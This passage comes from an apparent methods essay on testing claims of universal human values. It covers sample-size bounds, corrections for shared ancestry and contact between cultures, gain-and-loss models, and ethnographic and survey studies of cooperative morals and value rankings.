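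A frequentist rejects a hypothesis if it would make the observed data very improbable. Here that hypothesis is that exceptions exist but are rare, and the researcher has to decide how rare, because no finite sample can exclude every rate above zero. By the formula for the upper bound, ruling out an exception rate of 1% takes 299 independent languages without an exception, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Grambank, one of the most comprehensive databases of grammar, covers 2,430 languages, many of them closely related. Even checking all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages would not prove a rule inviolable, because the rule would also have to hold for extinct languages and for languages that nobody has spoken yet.

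Piantadosi and Gibson recommend a Bayes factor or a similar Bayesian measure. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. If a value has no exceptions, every culture sampled is certain to hold it. The probability of that result under the rival hypothesis depends on which exception rates are possible under it and how likely each one is. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the chance that 60 independent cultures all hold the value is 1 in 61, so the Bayes factor is 61 in favour of the strict universal.

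Few people who doubt that all cultures value care for children think half of them might not. A more realistic alternative is that exceptions are rare. If this alternative allows only exception rates up to 5%, a perfect record across 60 independent cultures favors universality by a Bayes factor of only 3.2. If it allows only rates up to 1%, the factor is 1.3, which is close to no evidence at all. With 14 independent cultures instead of 60, the factor for rates up to 5% falls to 1.4. A perfect record is therefore good evidence against the idea that cultures adopt a value at random, but it barely distinguishes a value held by all cultures from one held by nearly all.

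Culbertson, Schouwstra and Kirby (2020) apply the argument to word order in noun phrases. Some possible orders have never turned up, and many linguists take this as a sign of universal principles. But careful analyses exist for only about 700 languages, so any one order could be missing by chance. If those 700 languages were independent, the upper bound on a missing order's frequency would be about 0.4%. Piantadosi and Gibson conclude that linguists need methods other than counting languages to establish absolute universals. The same is true of values, for which samples are much smaller.

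Claims about tendencies have done better. Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, aimed to supply the measure of evidence that Piantadosi and Gibson had asked for. They tested 191 proposed universals of the form "if a language has X, it tends to have Y". When they treated languages as independent, 174 held up. When they accounted for ancestry and geography, 89 did, and only 60 of those also passed a test of whether the two features had evolved together.

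Greenberg proposed that languages which use only suffixes put words like "in" and "for" after the noun, and that languages which use only prefixes put them before it. This proposal fared poorly, and *Computational Typology* (2025) uses it to illustrate Galton's problem. Verkerk and her colleagues describe many of the failed universals as artefacts of dependence, but some may be real patterns for which too few independent cases remain. The 60 universals that survived, however, had evolved repeatedly in different families and regions, which a single common ancestor cannot explain. Universals first proposed from small or heavily Eurasian samples survived about as often as the rest.

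A universal value need only be found in nearly all cultures, so the impossible standard does not apply. But the researcher should define "nearly all" as a percentage before looking at the data. If it means at least 95% of cultures, finding the value in all of 59 independent cultures is enough. A single confirmed exception in a sample of 60 would raise the upper bound on the share of cultures without the value from 4.9% to 7.7%, and the researcher would need more cultures to support the 95% claim. If "nearly all" means 90%, 29 independent cultures without an exception are enough. The 60 related societies in the worked example are equivalent to about 14 independent ones, which is too few for either threshold and could support only the claim that at least four cultures in five hold the value.

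## Modelling shared ancestry and contact between cultures

The formula for the effective number of cultures uses the same correlation, ρ, for every pair of related cultures, but real cultures are related to different degrees. Sweden is closer to Denmark than to Iran, although the main languages of all three are Indo-European. Sweden has also traded for centuries with Finland, whose main language belongs to another family. A proximity matrix is a table of how close each pair of cultures is in geography or language descent. Researchers can use it to give each pair its own correlation.

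### Building the matrices

Claessens and colleagues built two proximity matrices for 269 nations. For the geographic one, they measured the distance between each pair of capitals, took its logarithm, rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted them from 1:

geographic proximity = 1 − scaled ln(distance)

Because of the logarithm, proximity falls as much when the distance between two capitals doubles from 500 to 1,000 kilometres as when it doubles from 5,000 to 10,000.

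The linguistic matrix took two steps. Claessens and colleagues started with the family trees in Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages, and joined them all at a single root. For two languages *j* and *k*, they found the most recent common ancestor *i* and calculated

*s*_jk = (*n*_r − *n*_i) / *n*_r

Here *n*_r is the number of branching points on the longest path leading to the root, and *n*_i is the number on the longest path leading to the common ancestor. If *n*_r is 20 and *n*_i is 5, the proximity is 0.75. Languages from different families have only the root as a common ancestor, so their proximity is 0.

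Most nations have speakers of several languages, so the second step averages over all of them. If *p*_lj is the share of nation *l* that speaks language *j*, the proximity of nations *l* and *m* is

*w*_lm = Σ_j Σ_k *p*_lj *p*_mk *s*_jk

Suppose 60% of one nation speak language A and 40% speak B, while everyone in another nation speaks C. If A and C have a proximity of 0.8 and B is unrelated to C, the nations' proximity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.48.

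Branching points are a crude measure of time, since linguists have divided some families much more finely than others. The matrix also doesn't distinguish descent from conquest, so it treats Mexico and Spain as closely related, although many Mexicans descend from people who spoke Nahuatl or Mayan languages.

### Adding the matrices to a regression

In an ordinary regression across countries, the outcome *y* depends on a predictor *x* and an error *e* that is independent for each country. Claessens and colleagues add a country effect, *u*:

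*y*_i = α + β*x*_i + *u*_i + *e*_i

The country effect is how much higher or lower country *i* scores on *y* than *x* predicts, for reasons it may share with related or neighbouring countries. In the statistical model, these effects correlate in proportion to the entries in the matrix, so Australia and New Zealand tend to get similar effects. If both score high on *x* and *y*, the model attributes part of the high *y* to what they share, and together they provide less evidence about β than two unrelated countries would.

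For language, the researcher fixes the correlations in advance. For geography, Claessens and colleagues used a Gaussian process, which estimates from the data how quickly resemblance fades with distance. At 1,000 kilometres, the estimated correlation was 0.96 for traditional values in one dataset but only 0.42 for economic growth in another.

In a tutorial on the method, Claessens applies it to simulated data for 36 wealthy countries. In the spatial example, the slope β falls from 0.55 to 0.32, and its 95% interval widens to [−0.13, 0.74]. In the ancestry example, the slope falls from 0.38 to 0.30, with an interval of [−0.04, 0.63]. Because this second interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no relationship, but they don't show that there is none. The tutorial's conclusion that the relationship "goes away" is too strong, since the slope fell by only a fifth and most of the interval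 is still positive.

### How much ancestry explains

Without the predictor *x*, the same method estimates how much of the variation between countries each matrix accounts for. The share attributed to shared ancestry is called the phylogenetic signal. Claessens and colleagues estimated it for the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, using 277,676 survey responses from 1981 to 2019. Ancestry accounted for about 50% of the variation between countries in traditional versus secular values and about 80% in survival versus self-expression values. They also found strong evidence of a phylogenetic signal in individualism and cultural tightness, which is how strictly a society enforces its norms.

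Geography mattered less for values. The evidence for a geographic signal was strong for traditional values and inconclusive for survival values and individualism, while for tightness there was strong evidence against one. Correcting only for distance would therefore miss most of the dependence in these measures.

A researcher could also use the signal to estimate ρ for each pair of countries, instead of the single guess that the design effect requires. In this kind of statistical model, the expected correlation between two countries is roughly the signal multiplied by their proximity. With a signal of 0.8, a pair with a linguistic proximity of 0.5 would have a correlation of 0.4, and an unrelated pair would have none.

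However, the estimates come from values on which countries differ. Ancestry could account for 80% of the differences in self-expression and still play no part in why all countries value, say, care for children. Countries with related languages also tend to share churches, legal systems and television programmes, so the 80% does not measure what parents pass on to their children.

### Which corrections work

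Researchers who study values have mostly ignored the non-independence of cultures. Claessens and colleagues reviewed 100 highly cited cross-national articles, half on economic development and half on cultural values. They counted any attempt at a correction, even a control for latitude, and still found that only 8% of the articles on values corrected at least one analysis, compared with 42% of those on development. They found no improvement over time, and articles on values in the most prestigious journals were less likely than others to include a correction.

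A correlation between countries may reflect only their location or shared ancestry. *Neighbours and relatives*, a paper on causal claims about cultural evolution, gives the example that countries with more Nobel prizes tend to have more IKEA stores, because both are concentrated in northern Europe.

Claessens and colleagues simulated datasets of 236 nations in which the predictor and the outcome were unrelated. They made both variables cluster by geography or by language, with clustering explaining 20%, 50% or 80% of the variation in each. They generated 100 datasets for each combination, analysed every dataset in eleven ways, and counted how often the 95% interval for the slope excluded zero, which should happen about 5% of the time. The table gives the results when clustering explained 80% of the variation in both variables.

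| Correction | False positives, spatial clustering | False positives, clustering by language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 36% |
| Latitude or longitude | Over 50% | Little change |
| Language family | Over 50% | 32% |
| Conley standard errors, which widen intervals to allow for clustering | At least 40% | Little change |
| Continent | 35% | Little change |
| Average of the predictor within 2,000 km | 6% | Little change |
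| Country effects correlated by location | 23% | Still too many |
| Country effects correlated by language | Still too many | Eliminated |

Correcting for the average within 2,000 kilometres worked well against spatial clustering, but it often missed real relationships of moderate strength that the researchers had put into the data.

Grouping countries by language family barely helps, even when the clustering follows language, because it leaves much of the resemblance within families uncorrected. *Computational Typology* explains that such a grouping treats Spanish as equally close to Greek and Portuguese, since all three are Indo-European. It also treats the languages within Mongolic, which began to diverge 700 to 800 years ago, as no closer to each other than those within Afro-Asiatic, which began to diverge more than 10,000 years ago.

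The success of the correlated country effects is more doubtful. *Leakage explains the apparent superiority of Bayesian random effect models*, a preregistered comment on the study, objects that the winning analyses used the same proximity matrix that had generated the simulated data, while the other methods were not given it. Once the comment's analysis removed this advantage, the winning methods did no better than most of the others. In *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, Claessens's team replies that a correction should match the process that produced the data, and that the failure of the common remedies is worrying whether or not a better one exists.

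Both points seem right. The simulations are good evidence that controls for latitude and language family leave many false positives, but weaker evidence that a proximity matrix solves the problem, because nobody knows what process produced real values. The table shows what happens when the researcher picks the wrong matrix. A sensible precaution is to run the analysis with several matrices and report how much the answer changes.

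### Published findings after correction

Claessens and colleagues also reanalysed twelve published correlations, six on economic development and six on values. All twelve had been statistically significant, and the team registered the list before running any corrections. After correction, some correlations shrank by as much as half, and six became compatible with zero. Four of these six were development correlations that became compatible with zero after correcting for geography, and the other two were values correlations that did so after correcting for ancestry.

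So four of the six findings on values survived, but that proportion is very uncertain with so few findings, and most of the analyses used fewer than 100 countries. Claessens and colleagues tested only the simplest version of nearly every finding, without the extra controls that the original articles added, and they say they cannot reject the original claims on this basis. Their results are a reason to distrust an uncorrected correlation, but they do not show that a third of the findings on values are false.

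The dependence also varied widely between outcomes. Ancestry accounted for an estimated 89% of the variation in women's labour force participation, but only 7% of the variation in confidence in institutions. Researchers therefore cannot apply the signal estimated for one value to another without some argument that the two depend on ancestry to a similar degree.

### When a correction does harm

*Non-Independence of Nations* (*Cross-Cultural Research*, 2025; in print February 2026) argues against correcting for non-independence by default. It separates three problems that researchers tend to conflate. The first is confounding, in which a third variable affects both the predictor and the outcome. The second is Galton's problem, the special case in which that third variable is shared ancestry or diffusion. The third is nuisance dependence, in which the clustering is unrelated to the predictor,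 so the slope is right on average but an uncorrected analysis misjudges its precision.

The paper uses simulations to show that a routine correction can remove bias, improve precision, have no effect, reduce precision or introduce bias. To work out which outcome to expect, researchers should start with a causal model, which they can draw as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether prosperity makes people more accepting of divorce. If a shared Protestant past made some countries both richer and more accepting, correcting for ancestry removes a bias. But prosperity may also increase trade, and trade may spread acceptance of divorce. Contact is then one of the ways prosperity has its effect, so correcting for contact removes part of what the researcher wanted to measure. The survey data may fit both causal accounts equally well, so the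 researcher has to use history or theory to choose between them.

Claessens and colleagues had themselves recommended in 2023 that researchers state their causal assumptions. In *Reply to: Controlling for non-independence of nations*, they answer an earlier commentary by Akaliyski, who made a similar case against default corrections. They welcome the discussion but think the commentary misreads them in places and overstates the dangers. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what to do when researchers are unsure which causal diagram is correct.

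The case for correcting for shared ancestry and contact is stronger for claims about universal values than for most correlations. Cultures can agree because they inherited a value from a common ancestor or borrowed it from one another, so a researcher who attributes the agreement to human nature without ruling out these explanations is assuming the conclusion.

Correcting for shared ancestry and contact could also remove real effects. Claessens and colleagues tested this by putting true relationships into their simulated data. Under spatial clustering, models with correlated country effects detected a true correlation of 0.3 at least 80% of the time. Under clustering by language, they reached that rate for a correlation of 0.5, and no other method did. This is reassuring, but the test favoured the correction because the simulation put the true relationship into the part of each variable that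 clustering did not explain, and the correction estimates the relationship from that part.

Real data also contain measurement error, which can bias the slope more after a correction for shared ancestry. Suppose that the true differences in a predictor have a variance of 0.8 between language families and 0.2 within them, and that survey error adds another 0.2. In an ordinary regression, error makes up 0.2 of a total variance of 1.2, so the slope comes out at about 83% of its true size. In an analysis that compares only cultures within the same family, error makes up 0.2 of a total of 0.4, so the slope comes out at half its true size. A model with correlated country effects gives a slope somewhere between these two. A smaller slope after correction may therefore mean that the original was inflated, that the correction increased the bias from measurement error, or both.

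*Ecological Threats and Cultural Systems* concluded that epidemics and natural disasters do not predict collectivism. It used the World Bank's regions to correct for dependence between countries, but acknowledges that this crude correction might have masked an effect of epidemics. It adds that researchers have no agreed way of grouping countries.

A good correction for shared ancestry can remove some correlations and preserve others. *Computational Typology* tested two correlations using a tree of 3,399 languages. The estimated correlation between prefixes and prepositions was 0.79 without correction. With the tree included, the two features still tended to change together as languages evolved, with a correlation of 0.35 between the changes. The correlation between the number of people who speak a language and the number of distinct sounds in it was 0.39 without correction, but with the tree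 included, the correlation between the changes was −0.04, which is compatible with zero.

The result for prefixes also calls for caution, because Verkerk and colleagues found little support for Greenberg's version of the same universal. They tested his stricter wording and corrected for geography as well as descent. *Computational Typology* used five degrees of prefixing and did not correct for contact between languages. Either difference might explain the disagreement, so support for a universal may depend on how it is worded or which corrections are applied.

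### Measuring contact

Geographic distance is a poor measure of contact today. Australia has closer ties with Britain than with many nearer countries, and a film can reach every country in the same week. Claessens and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations left out flows of people and information, as well as shared histories of colonialism.

*Cross-national interaction and cultural similarity* (Bonikowski, 2010) measured contact more directly. It covered 19 countries that took part in the World Values Survey around 1990, 1995 and 2000. It measured the distance between each pair of countries on the two axes of Inglehart's map, then tried to predict their similarity from trade, military alliances, armed conflicts, shared membership of intergovernmental organisations and, for 1990 only, international phone calls.

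Nineteen countries make 171 pairs, but the pairs overlap, since China–Spain and China–United States both include China. To allow for this, Bonikowski shuffled the countries' identities 5,000 times and checked how often a result as large as the real one came up by chance.

Similar levels of income and of religious attendance were the best predictors, and together accounted for 26% to 43% of the variation in similarity, depending on the year. Bonikowski then tested four kinds of shared heritage: empire, religious tradition, language family and region. Only membership of the same former empire predicted similar values. Bonikowski concludes that contact also matters, particularly trade and shared membership of organisations, but the results for single years are mixed. Trade predicted similarity in all three years when the other kinds of variable were left out. With everything included, trade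 predicted it only in 1990, and shared memberships only in 2000. Similar countries may also choose to trade with each other, so the direction of cause is uncertain.

The finding that language family does not matter seems to contradict the strong phylogenetic signal that Claessens and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that Bonikowski recorded only whether two countries belonged to the same language group, and used small groups such as Romance and Germanic. Spain and Sweden therefore counted as no more closely related than Spain and Japan. The sample was also much smaller. The empire groups put Spain with Argentina, Chile and Mexico, so they may capture some of the resemblance that the linguistic matrix assigns to descent.

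A researcher can turn any of these measures into a third proximity matrix, with an entry for each pair's trade or shared colonial past, and add it to the other two. Shared empire is the safest choice because it predates present-day values and so cannot result from them. Current trade is riskier, for the reason shown in the causal diagram about divorce.

### Estimating a pull towards a value

All these methods explain differences between cultures. If nearly every culture holds a value, there is little difference to explain and no slope to correct. A researcher can give related cultures less weight when calculating the share that hold the value, but even a well-weighted share of 90% has two possible explanations. The value may have been common long ago and be slowly disappearing, or cultures may keep returning to it after losing it. Only the second explanation would suggest that something in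 human life favours the value.

Biologists and linguists separate these possibilities by estimating how often lineages gain and lose a trait. Let *g* be the rate at which cultures without the value gain it, and *l* the rate at which cultures with the value lose it. If *p* is the share of cultures that hold the value, gains add *g*(1 − *p*) to it per unit of time and losses subtract *lp*. The share stops changing when the two are equal:

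long-run share = *g* / (*g* + *l*)

If every lineage starts with the value, the expected share after time *t* is

*p*(*t*) = *g*/(*g* + *l*) + *l*/(*g* + *l*) × e^(−(*g* + *l*)*t*)

If gain and loss both have a rate of 0.01, the share after 10 units of time is 0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−0.2), or 91%, and is falling very slowly towards 50%. If the gain rate is 0.9 and the loss rate is 0.1, the share after the same time is 90% and will stay there. A survey of present-day cultures would find almost the same prevalence in both cases, but only in the second do cultures gain the value at a higher rate than they lose it.

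The two cases differ in how the exceptions are distributed. When change is slow, a lineage that loses the value usually passes the loss on to all its descendants, so the exceptions cluster on a few branches of the tree. When change is fast, cultures that lose the value soon regain it, and the exceptions are scattered. The table shows how large this difference is.

| | Gain 0.01, loss 0.01 | Gain 0.9, loss 0.1 |
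|---|---|---|
| Share with the value after 10 units | 91% | 90% |
| Long-run share | 50% | 90% |
| If one culture lacks the value, chance that a relative also lacks it, when they split 1 unit ago | 89% | 22% |
| The same chance when they split 5 units ago | 50% | 10% |

To estimate the rates, a researcher needs a family tree and a record of which present-day cultures hold the value. For any pair of rates, a computer can calculate the probability of the observed pattern by working back from the tips of the tree to the root, allowing for every combination of ancestors with and without the value. The best estimates are the rates that make the observed pattern most probable. For values measured on a scale, *Computational Typology* describes a similar process, a "random walk on a leash", in which a trait drifts at random but tends to return to a long-run average.

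The method fails when every culture holds the value. If the common ancestor held it and the loss rate is zero, every descendant will hold it, whatever the gain rate. A high gain rate with a very low loss rate fits almost as well. The researcher then cannot tell whether everyone inherited the value once or societies continually reinvent it. A single exception does not help much, because it is evidence of a loss but not of a gain. To estimate the gain rate, the researcher needs cultures that hold the value although their ancestors did not. Old ethnographic records can help to identify them.

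Diffusion can also look like a pull toward a trait. On a family tree of languages, the Christianity of Tonga and Tuvalu would appear as two separate gains. Including the rest of the Pacific would make the estimated gain rate very high, even though the faith came from a few missionary societies. Gains in many lineages rule out inheritance from a single ancestor, but they are evidence of independent invention only if the researcher can also rule out contact.

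### A test on 191 universals of grammar

Verkerk and colleagues ran the fullest test of this kind, on 191 if-then universals of grammar. About a third passed both of their analyses. The number of languages available ranged from 329 to 2,226, with a median of 1,679.

The first analysis was a regression with correlated effects for descent and location, like the one Claessens and colleagues used for nations. The second extended the gain-and-loss process to two features, X and Y. A language can have neither feature, only X, only Y, or both, and it moves between these four states by gaining or losing one feature at a time. Verkerk and colleagues compared two versions of this process. In the first, the rates of gain and loss for one feature depend on whether the language has the other, and in the second, the features change independently. They repeated the comparison on 100 possible family trees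 of the world's languages. A universal passed only if the Bayes factor in favour of the first version was at least about 22,000 on nearly all the trees.

The second analysis used only the family trees, so by itself it could count borrowing as repeated evolution. Requiring each universal to pass the first analysis as well reduces this risk somewhat, although that analysis measured contact only by location.

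| Type of universal | Example | Tested | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A language with a special form for exactly two things also has a plural | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Narrow word order | If nouns come before numerals, they also come before adjectives | 65 | 24 (37%) |
| Broad word order | A particular word order goes with some other feature of grammar | 72 | 8 (11%) |
| Other | If possessed nouns agree with their possessors, verbs agree with their subjects | 24 | 4 (17%) |

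For the successful universals in the first two groups, languages moved towards the predicted combination faster than they moved away from it, which indicates that languages tend to change towards that combination. Verkerk and colleagues found no clear tendency in the other two groups. When they replaced the family tree in the first analysis with simple language families, 67 of the 89 universals that had passed still passed, so about a quarter of those results depended on how the analysis represented descent.

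The surviving universals evolved repeatedly, which counts against some linguists' argument that word-order patterns come from changes peculiar to particular families. Verkerk and colleagues accept, however, that a universal may be stronger in some lineages than in others. A gain-and-loss analysis that assumes the same rates everywhere would hide such differences. For example, a value might be strongly favoured among farming societies but not at all among foragers.

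Testing values this way would be harder. Researchers who call a value universal usually mean that it is present everywhere, whereas these linguistic universals are links between two features. The closest counterpart for values is Schwartz's claim that some values go together. Researchers also have far fewer cultures to work with than linguists have languages.

If cultures in many unconnected lineages kept returning to the same value, that would be strong evidence against the value coming from a single common ancestor. It would not show whether the cause was an inherited disposition or a problem that every society has to solve. Verkerk and colleagues describe a similar limit in research on languages. They suggest that shared pressures of thought and communication push languages towards the same solutions, but they say that large comparisons alone cannot identify those pressures, and they recommend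 experiments in which people learn artificial languages.

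## Checking the human evidence for universal values

A language model can encode universal values only if people hold some. Anthropologists' descriptions of small societies are evidence of which behaviour people praise, and national surveys show how important people say each of a list of values is to them.

### Seven cooperative behaviours in sixty societies

According to the theory of morality-as-cooperation, moral rules are solutions to problems of cooperation that arise in every society. The theory takes its list of problems from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. For example, two rivals for the same food do better if each displays strength and the weaker one gives way than if they fight to the death. The theory therefore predicts that people will admire both bravery and deference. It also predicts that they will approve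 of helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting other people's property.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested these seven predictions on 60 societies in the Human Relations Area Files. They collected 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009. The archive's indexers had filed some of these paragraphs under "Ethics" or "Norms", and the rest were found through keyword searches. Curry and Mullins read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented each behaviour as morally good, morally bad, or neither. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant.

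The coders' initial agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They resolved all their differences through discussion, which left 962 moral judgements. In 961 of these, the society approved of the cooperative behaviour. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated. Seven other passages about the Chuuk treated respect for property as good.

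| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval (of 60) | Passages approving | Passages disapproving | Initial agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 218 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Helping family | 47 | 214 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Helping the group | 44 | 127 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Reciprocating | 43 | 151 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 133 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Being brave | 32 | 101 | 0 | 0.65 |
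| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 17 | 0 | 0.14 |

These results support the claim that where the record contains a moral judgement of one of these behaviours, the judgement is almost always favourable. They are weaker evidence that every society holds all seven values, because the average society had evidence for only 4.4 of them. Curry's statement that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code" (World Economic Forum, 2019) goes well beyond the paper's description of the seven as "plausible candidates" for universal rules. The paper has evidence on fairness from only nine societies. Even if all nine were independent, the zero-exceptions bound would be 28%, compared with 5% for property.

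The study does not support a universal ranking either. The coders recorded only whether a value was present, but they had the impression that societies ranked the values differently. Some put family above the group and others did the reverse, and some insisted on revenge where others preferred to keep the peace.

Curry and colleagues tried to reduce dependence between societies (Galton's problem) by using the archive's Probability Sample Files, a random sample of 60 well-described societies stratified by region. They acknowledge that this does not remove the problem, and they made no statistical correction. Seven of the nine Pacific societies speak Austronesian languages, for instance, and seven of the eleven in the region around the Mediterranean are mainly Muslim. The seven values appeared about equally often in all six regions, which counts against explaining them by one language family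 or religion. But with only nine to eleven societies in each region, the comparison could have missed moderate differences.

All four explanations of a universal therefore remain possible. The theory combines common psychology with repeated invention, and the study was not designed to distinguish them. The wide distribution makes recent diffusion from a single source unlikely, but it does not rule out inheritance from a very old common ancestor. A gain-and-loss analysis would need a list of societies that lack each value, which cannot be drawn from these data.

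### What a text can show about a society's morals

When an ethnography does not mention a value, the society may lack it or the ethnographer may not have written about it. The coders found all seven values among the Libyan Bedouin and the Hokkien of Taiwan, but only one each among the Somali and the Khasi of India. The Somali very likely have more than one moral value. The coders also tended to find more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43), so the percentages are probably too low.

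But gaps in the record can also hide exceptions, because an ethnographer who finds no ideal of bravery may write about something else. Curry and colleagues say they would have noticed any explicit statement of indifference and found none, but this check works only where an ethnographer thought indifference worth recording.

Earlier researchers who rated societies on a scale found more variation. In results that Curry and colleagues review, loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 societies, but loyalty within the ethnic group reached the middle of the scale in only 45 of 86. Societies prescribed revenge in 48 of 80 cases. The loyalty ratings describe how loyal people are, not whether they consider loyalty good, so they do not contradict the newer result, but they show how much variation coders can find when "low" is one of the options.

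The selection of paragraphs probably also favoured the theory. The archive's definition of "Ethics" gives loyalty, courage and filial piety as examples of ideals, and cowardice and the "flouting of kinship obligations" as examples of breaches. Curry and colleagues searched for keywords such as "loyalty", "coward" and "thief" (listed in a supplement), and their coding rules counted even a mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Many of these English words imply a judgement. A writer who calls someone a coward, for example, is expressing disapproval. Some of the near-perfect agreement may therefore come from the ethnographers' vocabulary rather than from the people they described.

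Ethnographers also share training, so their descriptions of the 60 cultures would not be independent even if the cultures were. To qualify for the sample, a society needed at least 1,200 pages of reliable material and a professional ethnographer who had stayed for more than a year and knew the language. These rules improve the evidence but also favour observers who had learned to ask similar questions. Reciprocity, for example, has been a standard topic in anthropology since Marcel Mauss's essay on gifts in the 1920s, so fieldworkers on every continent have looked for it.

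Two accounts of the Navajo show how much a description of a culture's values can depend on the observer. One ethnographer wrote that the Navajo believe every debt must be repaid, while another wrote that they give help freely and have no concept of a moral obligation to return it.

### A word count for 256 societies

Both Navajo accounts appear in a larger study, *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024), which replaced human coders with a dictionary. The researchers listed words and phrases for upholding or violating each of the seven values, such as "kept her promise" and "renege" for reciprocity. They broadened the definition of bravery to include generosity. Five colleagues suggested additions, and many more came from WordNet, a database of related English words. The researchers then removed false matches by hand, such as WordNet's match between the "member" of a group and the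 male sexual organ.

For each of the 9,653 paragraphs that the archive files under "Ethics", a program calculated the percentage of words that came from each list. These paragraphs describe 256 societies, including the original 60. Another 75 societies in the archive had no such paragraphs.

To validate the dictionary, Alfano and colleagues used its scores to predict the human codes for 2,436 paragraphs about the original 60 societies. The predictions were right about 80% of the time. Human coders had found family values in 138 of the paragraphs. The dictionary identified 110 of these but also flagged 469 others, so four out of five of its positive results were wrong. A program that always answered "absent" for family values would have been right 94% of the time. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family.

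The table shows how these errors affect the estimated share of societies with each value.

| Value | Human coders, 60 societies | Dictionary, same 60 | Dictionary, other 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (heroism) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

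Alfano and colleagues argue that the dictionary makes similar errors everywhere, so the true percentages for the other 196 societies should be close to those for the original 60. That is plausible, but checking it would require people to code some of the 196. The dictionary found each value in a smaller share of the 196 than of the 60. This may be partly because the 196 had fewer paragraphs each, 37 on average compared with 41.

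A bigger limitation is that the dictionary cannot distinguish praise from blame. "Helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" would get the same score. Alfano and colleagues consider this a minor problem because the earlier study found approval in 99.9% of cases, but that assumes the earlier result also holds in the new societies. On its own, the larger study shows that ethnographers in most places mention these seven subjects when they write about morals, but not whether the societies approve of them.

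The study reports only minor regional variation, with region accounting for less than 6% of the variation between paragraphs for every value. However, for each value, at least half the paragraphs contained none of the words on its list. Paragraphs within a region therefore vary widely, and regional averages can be far apart even when region accounts for little of the total variation. For example, words for heroism made up 0.91% of the text about European societies but 0.27% of the text about North American ones. Such a gap could reflect the societies or the people who wrote about them.

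The sample of 256 societies does not provide four times as much evidence as the sample of 60. Alfano and colleagues included the whole archive, which meant giving up the sampling that had excluded some related societies, and they did not correct for shared ancestry or contact between societies. Their tests also treated paragraphs as independent, although the 9,653 paragraphs came from 1,389 documents.

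The study's most useful addition may be its counterexamples. Ethnographers reported that the Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, that the Pashtun admired daring theft by young men, and that Greek shepherds respected an animal thief who escaped capture. They also reported that the !Kung of southern Africa had no ideal of "brave, aggressive masculinity" and admired healers instead of fighters. Alfano and colleagues suggest that in such cases one cooperative value competes with another. This explanation fits the thefts well, since the Greek shepherds admired the thief's courage but still thought the theft was wrong. It fits the !Kung less well, because that passage describes a missing ideal, not one that another value overrides.

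### Objections to the theory of cooperation

In a comment printed with the 2019 paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what evidence could refute the theory. Some utilitarians deny that family ties have special moral weight, and some anarchists reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues replied that they had looked for such views in their 60 societies and found none, so these utilitarians and anarchists are probably outliers. The reply is fair for a claim about whole cultures, since the definition of a universal value does not require every individual to agree.

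Bloom also objected that people moralise much that has little to do with cooperation, including sex and the treatment of the dead. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban gave another example, the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which they say has caused starvation. Curry and colleagues answered that sexual morality may be about cooperating over sex. For example, adultery breaks an agreement between partners, and marriage helps two people raise children together. They suggested that disposing of corpses carelessly endangers other people's health, and that Hindus may protect cows as symbolic family members or as markers of group identity.

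These explanations may be correct, but if researchers can redescribe almost any rule as cooperation after the fact, the theory rules out very little. This dispute matters less for the survey's main finding, because approval of family loyalty could be universal even if cooperation explained only half of morality. It matters more for compiling a complete list of universals, because a search based on one theory may miss values outside it.

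Other critics make the same point. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects disgust, which Moral Foundations Theory covers under purity. *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* warns that using theories as a guide to common moral patterns leads to reductionism. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* instead derives its categories from traditional lists of acts said to bring divine punishment. These lists could reveal religious concerns that a codebook based on cooperation leaves out.

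The philosopher David Wong raised a different problem, that societies can share values and still resolve conflicts between those values differently. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow righteousness over his father. Both valued family and justice, but they disagreed about which comes first even though they belonged to the same tradition. The fact that societies share values is therefore poor evidence that they rank them the same way.

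### A shared ranking of values

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, looked directly for a shared ranking of values. They averaged ratings from the Schwartz Value Survey for each of Schwartz's ten values. Their main evidence came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, and they checked the result with about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and 19,000 college students in 54, covering 63 nations in all.

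In the 13 main samples, benevolence ranked first, followed by self-direction and universalism, which tied. Security and conformity came next, then achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. The teachers' averages correlated at 0.98 with those of the main samples, and the students' at 0.97. The largest difference in order was that students ranked achievement fourth instead of sixth.

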